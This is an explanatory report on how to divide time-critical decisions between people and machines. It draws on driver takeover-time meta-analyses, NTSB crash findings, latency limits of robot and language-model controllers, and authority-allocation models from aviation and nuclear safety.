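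Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation often quoted with this average, 1.45 seconds, measures variation between the condition means, not between individual drivers, so designs that use it to estimate how much drivers differ will be wrong.

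To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task without holding anything, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
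| Takeover request, instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for types of signal come from five or fewer studies each, so they are rough.

How much a second task delays a driver's takeover depends on the kind of task. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a separate meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts such tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model showed a clear delay from tasks that occupy the eyes and from holding a device, but none from listening or mental effort. A driver holding a phone needs time to put it down and move an arm back to the wheel. A film on a mounted screen therefore delays the first response less than the same film on a handheld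 phone, though this doesn't show whether the driver then responds correctly.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In pairs of conditions that differed in time budget, the mean takeover time was 1.35 seconds longer with the larger budget. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with spare time check their mirrors and shift in their seats before taking the wheel, as they should. Some rushed drivers respond quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving too hard. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an unsafe response, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a low mean as a design target.

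### Why the slow drivers matter most

Older reviews suggested allowing a distracted driver around 7 to 10 seconds to take over. This is well above the average response time of 2.72 seconds because most people respond quickly, but a few take far longer than the average.

Suppose takeover times across drivers follow a lognormal curve (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows with the mean (correlation 0.82), so suppose it grows in proportion. The share of drivers who take over too late is then:

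| Time budget | Late with hands free | Late with a phone in hand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 71% |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 2% |

This applies the nuclear analysts' Pₜ to cars. If the time budget equals the mean response time, two in five drivers respond too late. With a 7-second budget, using a phone makes a late response five times as likely, although it raises the mean by little more than a second. If a manufacturer's cars issue 100,000 urgent requests a year to drivers with their hands free, a 2 percent rate of late responses means about 2,000 of those drivers will respond too late.

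The top row probably overstates the share of late takeovers, because real drivers hurry when they have only three seconds, and the bottom row probably understates it, because a smooth curve leaves out people who do not respond at all. If one driver in 200 is asleep, the share of late takeovers at 10 seconds rises from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, and it is still 0.5 percent at 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published means exclude participants who never reacted, which makes people look faster than they are. They also say that their data cannot show how much time is safe, since crashes may depend on drivers far slower than the 99th percentile.

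### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. That might not matter for comparisons, because using a phone should slow people down both in a simulator and on a motorway, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in mean takeover time between crude and elaborate simulators. The absolute times are harder to apply to real roads. Volunteers may react faster than ordinary drivers because they know that something is going to happen. In 92 of the studies, the same volunteers also went through several conditions, and the second takeover is about a second faster than the first. But some volunteers may not bother to hurry, because a crash in a simulator is harmless.

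The two crashes that the NTSB investigated show what the experiments leave out. Both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In February 2024, one of them was travelling at about 75 miles per hour (120 kilometres per hour) when it hit a Honda stationary in the middle lane of a San Antonio highway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit. The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds, more than four times the average takeover time in the experiments, but neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

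The car's camera showed that in the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. Over the last half-minute, he looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. Another driver, who was steering her car herself, had come upon the same Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

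A simulator experiment that the NTSB describes helps explain why such glances are not enough. Horrey and Wickens made a hazard appear only after drivers looked back at the road from a task inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After glances away of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. These drivers were steering by hand, whereas the man in San Antonio was not, and his eyes never stayed on the road for half a second.

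The second crash, a week later in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver had been drinking, was probably holding a phone, and was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed, she could have seen the stopped cars around the bend for at most about 5 seconds before reaching them, and a car ahead of her that swerved out of the way may have shortened this further. At the speed limit, she would have had nearly 8 seconds. Capping automated driving at the speed limit is therefore also a decision about how to divide control between car and driver, because it gives the driver more time to respond.

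The two crashes show that a failure can occur without a takeover request, a situation that the standard experiment rarely includes. Of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, 486 come from conditions with a request. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle in its path only 0.4 seconds before impact. Even an instant alarm would have come too late, given the half-second lag between nerve and muscle that Cummings describes. The driver had to notice, without any prompt, that the car had not detected the vehicle. Laboratory results on vigilance and complacency are a better guide to that task than takeover times are. Two crashes cannot show how often drivers fail to respond, because investigators do not examine the cases where a driver braked in time.

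Evidence from larger numbers of cars points the same way, though less dramatically. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety which found that cars with level 2 systems crashed no less often than the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. This does not support the idea that a driver with a level 2 system is safer than a driver with good automatic emergency braking. However, the study covered only two manufacturers and model years up to 2019, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems.

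### Do training, alerts and driver monitoring help?

Practice has one of the larger effects in the takeover experiments. Drivers take over one second faster on their second attempt, a large gain from a few minutes of training. The gain may not last, since the experiments usually measure it in the same session or the next. A driver who took over once at the dealership and then didn't need to for two years would be as out of practice as the operators Bainbridge described. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular simulator practice where that was impossible, but also noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Airlines can require their pilots to practise in these ways, but carmakers have no comparable power over their customers.

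Designers should use sound or vibration for alerts, not a light alone. Further refinements bring only small gains. For example, signals that indicate the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on mean takeover time, although they might improve what drivers do next. An alert also can't prompt a takeover until the machine has detected a problem.

Driver monitoring avoids that weakness because the camera is aimed at the driver instead of the road, so in principle it can catch inattention before any hazard appears. Ford's version sounded an alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds and, if the driver kept ignoring it, would slow the car almost to a halt. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The driver in San Antonio received two alerts in his last half-minute, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and looked back at the screen after each one. The system classed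 him as attentive for the final five seconds. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's eyes as directed at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. When NTSB investigators put a test driver in the same position, they found that the system could not distinguish looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel from looking at the road behind it.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, published stricter criteria in October 2025. A top-rated car must respond when the driver looks away for more than 3 seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a look at the road lasting 2 full seconds resets the count. The driver in San Antonio would have easily exceeded the 10-second limit, and none of his recorded glances at the road would have been long enough to reset the count. The NTSB wants American regulators to set their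 own requirements and Ford to count accumulated short distractions.

A system that followed rules like Euro NCAP's would probably detect the San Antonio pattern, but a driver who had already ignored two alerts might have ignored a third. If the driver does not respond, the system has to act, for example by slowing the car early enough to give the driver more time. It also has to allow for drivers who watch the road without paying attention, because a camera can show that a driver is looking at a stopped car but not that the driver has understood it is stopped.

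Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers put less effort into new kinds of alert and more into giving drivers enough time, through longer-range sensors or warnings from other vehicles. They would also forbid handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible. This is sound advice for cars that can detect their own limits several seconds in advance, but takeover times measured in a simulator cannot justify relying on the driver if the car lacks that ability.

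## What limits the decisions of robots and other AI systems?

Machines can be too slow to prevent harm. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors detected the stopped vehicle too late for the car or its driver to avoid it. Machines can also misread a situation without indicating any uncertainty. Engineers can at least measure a machine's speed more exactly than a person's, because they can run the same program on the same emergency thousands of times.

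### Computing against a deadline

An anytime algorithm is a program that improves its answer as it runs and can return its best answer so far at any moment. Dean and Boddy described such programs in the 1980s, at about the same time as Horvitz, who called the idea flexible computation. Planners for robot arms often work this way, first finding any path that reaches the goal and then improving it (*Learning When to Quit*, 2021).

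To decide how long the program should run, an engineer tries it on many sample problems and records how good its answer is after each interval. The result is a performance profile, which *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) defines as the expected quality of the answer as a function of computing time.

Suppose a robot cart is bringing housings to the assembly cell at 2 metres per second when it detects a pallet 5 metres ahead. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it can travel for 4 metres, or 2 seconds, before it must brake. Stopping is safe but wastes time, because somebody has to come and move the pallet, so the cart uses the 2 seconds to look for a way around. The longer it looks, the better the route it finds, but the closer it gets to the pallet, the more it has to slow down to steer past. Suppose this slowing loses 3 seconds of work for each half-second of searching.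 The table gives the expected seconds of work saved compared with stopping.

| Search time | Saving from the best route so far | Cost of the delay | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 second | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.5 seconds | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The cart should stop searching after one second, although it has two, because another half-second of searching would save 2 seconds on the route but lose 3. Comparing the gain and loss from the next bit of searching works here because the gains keep shrinking. A designer who fixes the search time in advance is in effect looking for a bounded-optimal program, which is the best program for the cart's own computer.

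The cart's stopping distance, not the profile, sets the braking deadline, and if the cart has no safe route by then, it must brake. On a wet floor it might need 2 metres to stop, which leaves only 1.5 seconds. *Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* (2010) distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance. An interruptible algorithm is safer for the cart, because a contract algorithm set for 2 seconds might not have a route after 1.5.

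An average profile can also mislead in a particular case. A motion planner's answer may barely improve for a while and then improve sharply when the planner finds a route on the other side of an obstacle. *Learning When to Quit* addresses this with a stopping rule that is learned from recorded runs and applied to the progress on the current problem. Checking progress also takes time, and Hansen and Zilberstein included a cost for each check in their stopping policy.

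A processor that runs several anytime algorithms must divide its time among them. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that finding the best division is computationally hard even for an agent that can predict exactly how each algorithm's results will improve with time. This is a good reason to give collision detection its own processor instead of having it share one with route planning.

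### Large models in a moving world

Large AI models are usually much slower than the cart's planner, but designers have good reason to want them. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every dedicated controller. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months.

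The same article notes that robots are still slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands per second, while the language models of mid-2026 could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without extended reasoning. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, are faster, but *UniFS* (2026) puts them at 1 to 10 decisions per second, which is still too slow for stable control when things are moving.

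Engineers therefore often pair a slow planner with a fast controller. The planner is a large model that works out what is in the scene and what the task requires. The controller is a much smaller model that combines the planner's latest output with new camera images to move the robot. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Helix, in which the planner has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times per second, while the controller has 80 million and runs 200 times per second. The two speeds are closer in *NebulaVLA* (2026), where the planner runs about 10 times per second and the controller about 20.

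The controller in such a pair acts on a description of the scene that may be out of date. When Yang and colleagues slowed the planner's updates to one every two seconds, success on a set of simulated arm tasks fell to 61.4 percent. They then trained the controller with descriptions of varying ages and gave it the measured age of each one. Success rose to 95.5 percent, close to the 97.5 percent of a system trained and run at the same update rate. The objects in these tasks move only when the robot moves them, so an old description remains mostly correct.

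Delays reduce a robot's success much more when its target is moving. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had simulated arms handle objects that moved at up to 0.2 metres per second, and added delays of up to a quarter of a second. When the arm had to set a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second, a 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5 to 40.5 percent. Picking up a moving bowl was easier, and success fell only from 86.5 to 74 percent. With almost stationary targets, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points.

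Part of the problem is the age of the images. If the robot makes H movements per decision and the delay lasts as long as L movements, the average movement relies on an image that is

(H − 1)/2 + L

movements old. In these tests the robot made five movements of 50 milliseconds each, so its images were 100 milliseconds old on average with no delay and 200 milliseconds old with a delay of 100. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres, and the tolerance for placing the bowl is only 3. The gripper in the assembly cell moves at 1 metre per second, so in the same time it would travel 20 centimetres, which is the arm's whole stopping distance.

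The robot also loses time if it stands still while the model computes. Letting it continue its earlier plan during a 200-millisecond delay raised its success rate at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5 to 81.5 percent with one model and from 57 to 92 percent with another, but only from 30 to 32 percent with a third. Continuing the plan did not reliably restore success at the bowl task, where the age of the images matters more.

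Where a robot's computer is can therefore determine whether the robot is good enough for a job. Wen and colleagues simulated the same model setting a bowl on a slower-moving plate, using the best way of running the model on each system. It succeeded 95 percent of the time with a delay of 38 milliseconds, typical of a nearby server, and 84.5 percent of the time with an onboard computer's delay of 73 milliseconds. With a slow connection to a distant server, the delay was 218 milliseconds and the success rate fell to 41.5 percent.

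### When the model is still reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering can take many seconds, but most tests don't show the effect of this delay because they pause the environment while the model thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removed the pause from three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced after the model had produced a set number of tokens, or word fragments, whether or not it had chosen a move. An agent that planned at length with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest pace and 0.05 at the fastest.

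An agent that reacted at every step acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues then ran a fast agent and a slow one together, and let the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. The pair scored 0.90 at the slowest pace and 0.58 at the fastest. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) uses a similar design in simulated fires, floods and windstorms, where a reflex agent acts immediately and a language model then checks and corrects the plan.

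Newer and stronger models have the same difficulty. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), Pan, Li and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, with Jev, a fast model that only chooses from a list of actions. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when they paused for it, but Jev did far better when the games kept running. The table gives average progress towards a target set for each game, on a scale from 0 to 100.

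| Model | Average response time | Score with the games running |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 seconds | 12.22 |
| Open-Jev-2B | 0.41 seconds | 1.65 |
| Jev | 0.52 seconds | 13.51 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 seconds | 16.62 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.60 seconds | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 7.72 seconds | 2.44 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 seconds | 1.51 |

Speed alone is not enough, since Open-Jev-2B was faster than Jev but did almost as badly as GPT-6.1-sol. The models also received written descriptions of each game instead of images, so a robot that had to interpret camera images would face further delays and errors.

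Pan and colleagues used the slow model without waiting for it. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. This method suits a factory fairly well because the slow model can work overnight, but it requires a simulator in which failures are harmless and repeatable.

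Some of the slowness comes from the way developers train these models. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to play Snake in a game that waited for its moves. When the game then ran at its fastest pace, the model earned only 0.02 of the possible reward. It earned 0.85 when they instead trained it against a running clock, showed it changes in the game while it was still reasoning, and gradually increased the pace. It earned 0.60 on a version of Snake it had not trained on. Training can therefore help a reasoning model act in real time, but a result from a small model in a simple game may not carry over to a large model controlling a robot.

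### Errors without warning

A faster computer would not help a machine that has misread the situation. The three models that Wen, Xu and colleagues tested all succeeded about 97 percent of the time with objects in their usual starting positions. When the plate started elsewhere and hardly moved, the models succeeded at setting down the bowl 93.5, 74 and 56 percent of the time, even with no delay. All three still picked up the bowl at least 98 percent of the time. An engineer could not have predicted from the scores for the usual positions which model would fail or at which task.

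A robot may also carry on when it should recognize that something is wrong. When Yang and colleagues gave their system instructions that did not fit the scene, it kept moving objects anyway. They then trained the planner on mismatched examples to judge whether an instruction was achievable. It learned to freeze the robot when the instruction was not achievable, with no loss of success on achievable tasks. Developers can therefore teach a machine to recognize a kind of error they have thought of. To look for kinds that developers miss, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, had people and chatbots repeatedly challenge a robot's model of its surroundings. In one simulated setting the improvement levelled off after about six rounds, and they acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of "unknown unknowns".

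Language models are getting better at spotting a bad action before a robot takes it. Berman and colleagues used them to supervise a trained controller for a robot arm, and newer models more often recognized that a proposed movement would fail and were less likely to accept everything. But a supervisor can do as much damage by rejecting good movements as by accepting bad ones, and the controller did slightly better alone than with the best supervisors, except on tasks it could not do alone.

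The most extensive figures on whether leading models recognize their own ignorance come from a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and engineering, for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A model may decline to answer. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

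wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined).

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, about 4 percent. When these models could not answer correctly, they nearly always declined or gave a partly correct answer.

A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0 percent, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A model that answered 60 percent correctly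 and had a rate of 4 percent would be wrong on 4 percent of the remaining questions, or only 1.6 percent of the total, but somebody else would have to answer about 38 percent. A designer has to weigh those unanswered questions against the errors avoided.

These figures are only indirect evidence about robots. A model can decline a question about law without doing harm, but a robot that declines to choose may still be moving and could cause harm. The questions are also clearly written, have known answers and don't change while the model is answering. Still, the results are a reason not to let a machine decide whenever it reports no doubt. If a model fails to report doubt about half of its errors on written questions, a designer would need good evidence that such reports are more reliable in a factory. Some robots can ask for help with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only under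 certain conditions.

An allocation rule can assume that a machine is fast where its model of the situation holds. The light curtain's model only covers whether something has broken a beam, and its circuit can safely brake without human approval. Where the model may not hold, the rule should treat the machine's choices as uncertain, even if the machine reports high confidence. The designer can base the rule partly on conditions that a sensor or clock can check independently, such as the age of an image or whether the light level or an object's position is outside the tested range. However, a controller that can measure an image's age to the millisecond may still have no way to detect that the image fails to show a hand that is present.

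## Who should decide when only seconds remain?

When the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing, an onboard computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. The driver may respond too late to a warning, but the computer may have misjudged the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two options with a probability model that allows for both kinds of failure.

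The computer in their model first judges whether the traffic is unsafe. If so, it then judges whether the driver is already braking. U stands for traffic that really is unsafe and NA for a driver who really is taking no action, while quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognizes an unsafe situation, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it recognizes a driver's failure to act. If the two judgements fail independently, a warning prevents the accident with probability

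P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA) · P(driver acts|warning).

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver, so the last factor drops out:

P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA).

Suppose the computer is right 99 percent of the time in each of its two judgements, and 80 percent of drivers act on a warning. The warning then prevents 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 78 percent, of the accidents, and automatic braking prevents 98 percent. In 1,000 emergencies, about 216 drivers would crash with the warning and 20 with automatic braking. Even with perfect sensors, 200 drivers would still crash with the warning because they failed to act on it.

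The 80 percent can include only drivers who act in time. In the takeover experiments, mean response times averaged 2.72 seconds, so a warning two seconds before the last chance to brake would come too late for many drivers who intended to obey it.

### The price of a false alarm

The computer may also judge a safe road to be unsafe. If S stands for a safe situation, the probability of a needless intervention while the driver is not braking is

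P("U"|S) · P("NA"|NA).

This is the same for both options, but the consequences differ. A needless warning annoys the driver and weakens trust in the system, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one. The computer can also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. That error is rare because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal, and its only effect is that the car brakes somewhat harder than the driver expected.

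To choose between the options, a designer has to add frequencies and costs to these probabilities. Suppose there are N safe moments for every emergency in which the driver fails to act. Let C be the harm done by an accident, B the harm done by needless braking and W the harm done by a needless warning. Replacing the warning with automatic braking prevents more accidents but turns every needless warning into needless braking. The change reduces total harm if

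P("U"|U) · (1 − P(driver acts|warning)) · C > N · P("U"|S) · (B − W).

P("NA"|NA) multiplies both sides, so it cancels. A better sensor for the driver's behaviour therefore increases the difference between the two options without changing which one is better.

If N is 10,000 and the computer raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 safe moments, automatic braking produces about 51 needless brakings for each extra accident it prevents. If we ignore the small harm of a needless warning, automatic braking is worth having if a needless braking does less than about 1/51 as much harm as an accident. The table shows how the number of needless brakings per extra accident prevented changes, with P("U"|U) kept at 0.99.

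| False alarms per 10,000 safe moments | Drivers who act on a warning in time | Needless brakings per extra accident prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 51 |
| 10 | 98% | 505 |
| 1 | 80% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |

In the last row, the computer waits a little longer before deciding. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting lets it collect more information and raise fewer false alarms, but leaves the driver less time to respond. Both effects favour automatic braking, up to the moment when the brakes can no longer stop the car. A designer can also combine an early warning, which does little harm when it is wrong, with automatic braking at the last moment.

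### Blocking what the driver wants to do

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to steer into the path of a faster car. The computer has to work in the opposite order than in the first case. It infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

The system can respond with a warning, hard protection or soft protection. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes. If A means that the driver really is about to change lanes, hard protection prevents the collision with probability P("A"|A) · P("U"|U). For a warning or soft protection, that probability is multiplied by the probability that the driver gives up the manoeuvre.

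Suppose the computer detects 90 percent of intended lane changes and 99 percent of approaching cars. Hard protection then prevents 89 percent of the collisions. Soft protection prevents 80 percent if 90 percent of drivers yield to a stiff wheel, and a warning prevents 71 percent if 80 percent of drivers heed it.

All three intervene by mistake equally often. When the lane is clear, a warning is a nuisance and a stiff wheel takes some effort to overcome, but hard protection prevents the manoeuvre. A driver trying to swerve around a ladder on the road could hit it because the computer wrongly classified an empty lane as occupied. Inagaki and Sheridan expect such mistakes to be hard to eliminate. Engineers tend to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and attitude to risk.

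Protection has one advantage over a warning when the computer wrongly infers that the driver wants to change lanes. A driver going straight will not notice a stiffer steering wheel if it makes no sound, but will certainly notice a warning.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested these designs in a driving simulator with a computer that never made mistakes. Warnings were not effective enough because some drivers ignored them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do.

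The drivers' reluctance seems reasonable, because real computers make mistakes and hard protection leaves the driver no way to correct them. Soft protection is probably the better default for lane changes, although a driver who is confidently wrong can override it.

### Stopping a takeoff

As an aircraft accelerates for takeoff, the better decision-maker can change within a few seconds. If an engine fails, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue, because too little runway remains to stop. V1 depends on factors including the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

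The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki modelled this by comparing the expected losses after an alert when the pilot decides and when the computer decides.

A simplified version shows why the answer depends on speed. Suppose that 10 percent of pilots hesitate and decide too late, while the rest decide correctly, even when an alert is false. The computer stops the aircraft immediately at every alert, but 5 percent of alerts are false. Late decisions and needless stops both do more harm at higher speeds, so the harm values in the table, which are in arbitrary units, rise with speed.

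| Speed at the alert | Cost of a late decision | Cost of a needless stop | Expected loss, pilot decides | Expected loss, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| In between | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Just below V1 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

Inagaki's full model gives the same pattern. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, because there is time to check the alert, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. In the simplified version, the middle row would favour the computer if a tired crew hesitated twice as often, and the pilot if the sensor gave twice as many false alerts.

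In his original paper on the problem, Inagaki presents this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof is about the model, so an airline would need data on how often its pilots hesitate and how often its alerts are false to determine the aircraft speed at which authority should pass between pilot and automation.

Another way to help the pilot is to improve the display. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies while under pressure. Inagaki showed that a pilot who keeps authority throughout the takeoff needs a display that directly says "Go" or "Abort". But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between people and the computer did. Inagaki does not report the size of the difference.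 A plausible reason for it is that the pilot still needs time to notice a clearer message and act on it.

Aircraft designers already delay some warnings when pilots have only seconds to decide. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1, the highest speed at which pilots can safely begin to abort the takeoff. The pilots still decide what to do, but the aircraft controls when they get some of the information that bears on the decision.

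### When the time budget is measured in minutes

Nuclear engineers make the same comparison on a longer time scale. If a reactor needs an action sooner than its operators can reliably diagnose the fault and act, a machine must perform the action or the designer must change the plant. This rule comes from the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the first edition of the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8.

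The second edition, published in 1994, sets minimum times that are longer for rarer events (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014, *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*). In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as opening a valve or starting a pump.

| Type of event | Expected number per reactor per year | Minutes for diagnosis | Minutes for action |
|---|---|---|---|
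| Moderately frequent | 0.1 or more | 5 | 1 + n |
| Infrequent | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 | 3 + n |
| Limiting fault | 0.000001 to 0.01 | 20 | 5 + n |

Suppose that, after a limiting fault, someone must open two valves and start a pump within 25 minutes. The standard allows 20 minutes for diagnosis and 8 for action, a total of 28, so the designer cannot rely on the operators. Combining the three steps into a single manipulation would cut the total to 26 minutes, which is still too long. With 30 minutes available, the operators could do the job by hand.

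These are minimum times for judging a design. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) excludes using them to predict how long operators will take under a particular procedure. Lee and colleagues describe them as 95 percent estimates based on simulator measurements, so perhaps one response in twenty would take longer. The time-reliability curve in the Swain and Guttmann handbook is less favourable, with a 10 percent chance that a crew has not diagnosed an event after ten minutes.

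Plants have assumed very different operator response times for the same accident. Lee and colleagues discuss a break in the letdown line, which carries coolant out of the reactor system. One American design assumed that operators would act after 10 minutes, but Korean plants modelled on it assumed 30. If operators need to perform only one manipulation, the standard would give 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often engineers expect the break to happen. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too conservative because the calculated accident gets worse during the assumed delay.

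People can also disagree about how to count manipulations. In 2008, American nuclear companies proposed a method for estimating response times when an accident coincides with a failure of the digital control system. They counted opening two valves and starting a pump as one manipulation if all the controls were on the same touch screen, and as three if the operator had to move between screens. At a minute per manipulation, putting the controls on one screen would cut the estimated response time by two minutes. The companies also argued that diagnosis would take no longer than one manipulation if the alarms were clear enough. NRC staff (2008) replied that this did not seem realistic, because such a failure would set off a cascade of alarms. The staff had the better argument, since the conditions that require quick action also make diagnosis harder.

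The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions need. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

American regulators add a test with real crews. Under NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for the staff who review plant designs, the company must time its crews in a simulator of the plant. Each crew's time plus a safety margin must be less than the time available. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If 25 minutes are available, the slowest crew takes 17 and recovery takes 6, the plant passes with 2 minutes to spare. If the slowest crew takes 20 minutes, the plant fails and the company should consider automation. According to the guide, the intervals in ANSI/ANS-58.8 may also be inaccurate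 for modern control rooms because engineers validated them on analog controls.

### How much safer is the automatic version?

The time rule identifies actions that people cannot perform soon enough, but it does not settle whether a machine should also take over actions that people have time to perform. American regulators left that question open for 22 years as Item B-17.

According to NRC's *Item B-17*, analysts in 1982 assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident began and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. If these assumptions were right, automating an early action would make failure a hundred times less likely, and automating a later one, ten times less likely.

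The estimated benefit was nevertheless small. Changes at 143 plants would cost $72 million and prevent about one core melt in every 2.6 million years of reactor operation. The calculation may have understated the benefit, because the analysts multiplied the risk from operator error by the share of all actions that operators perform, although this risk already came from operators alone. Without that step, the estimated reduction in risk would be about five times as large. NRC said that a more careful analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

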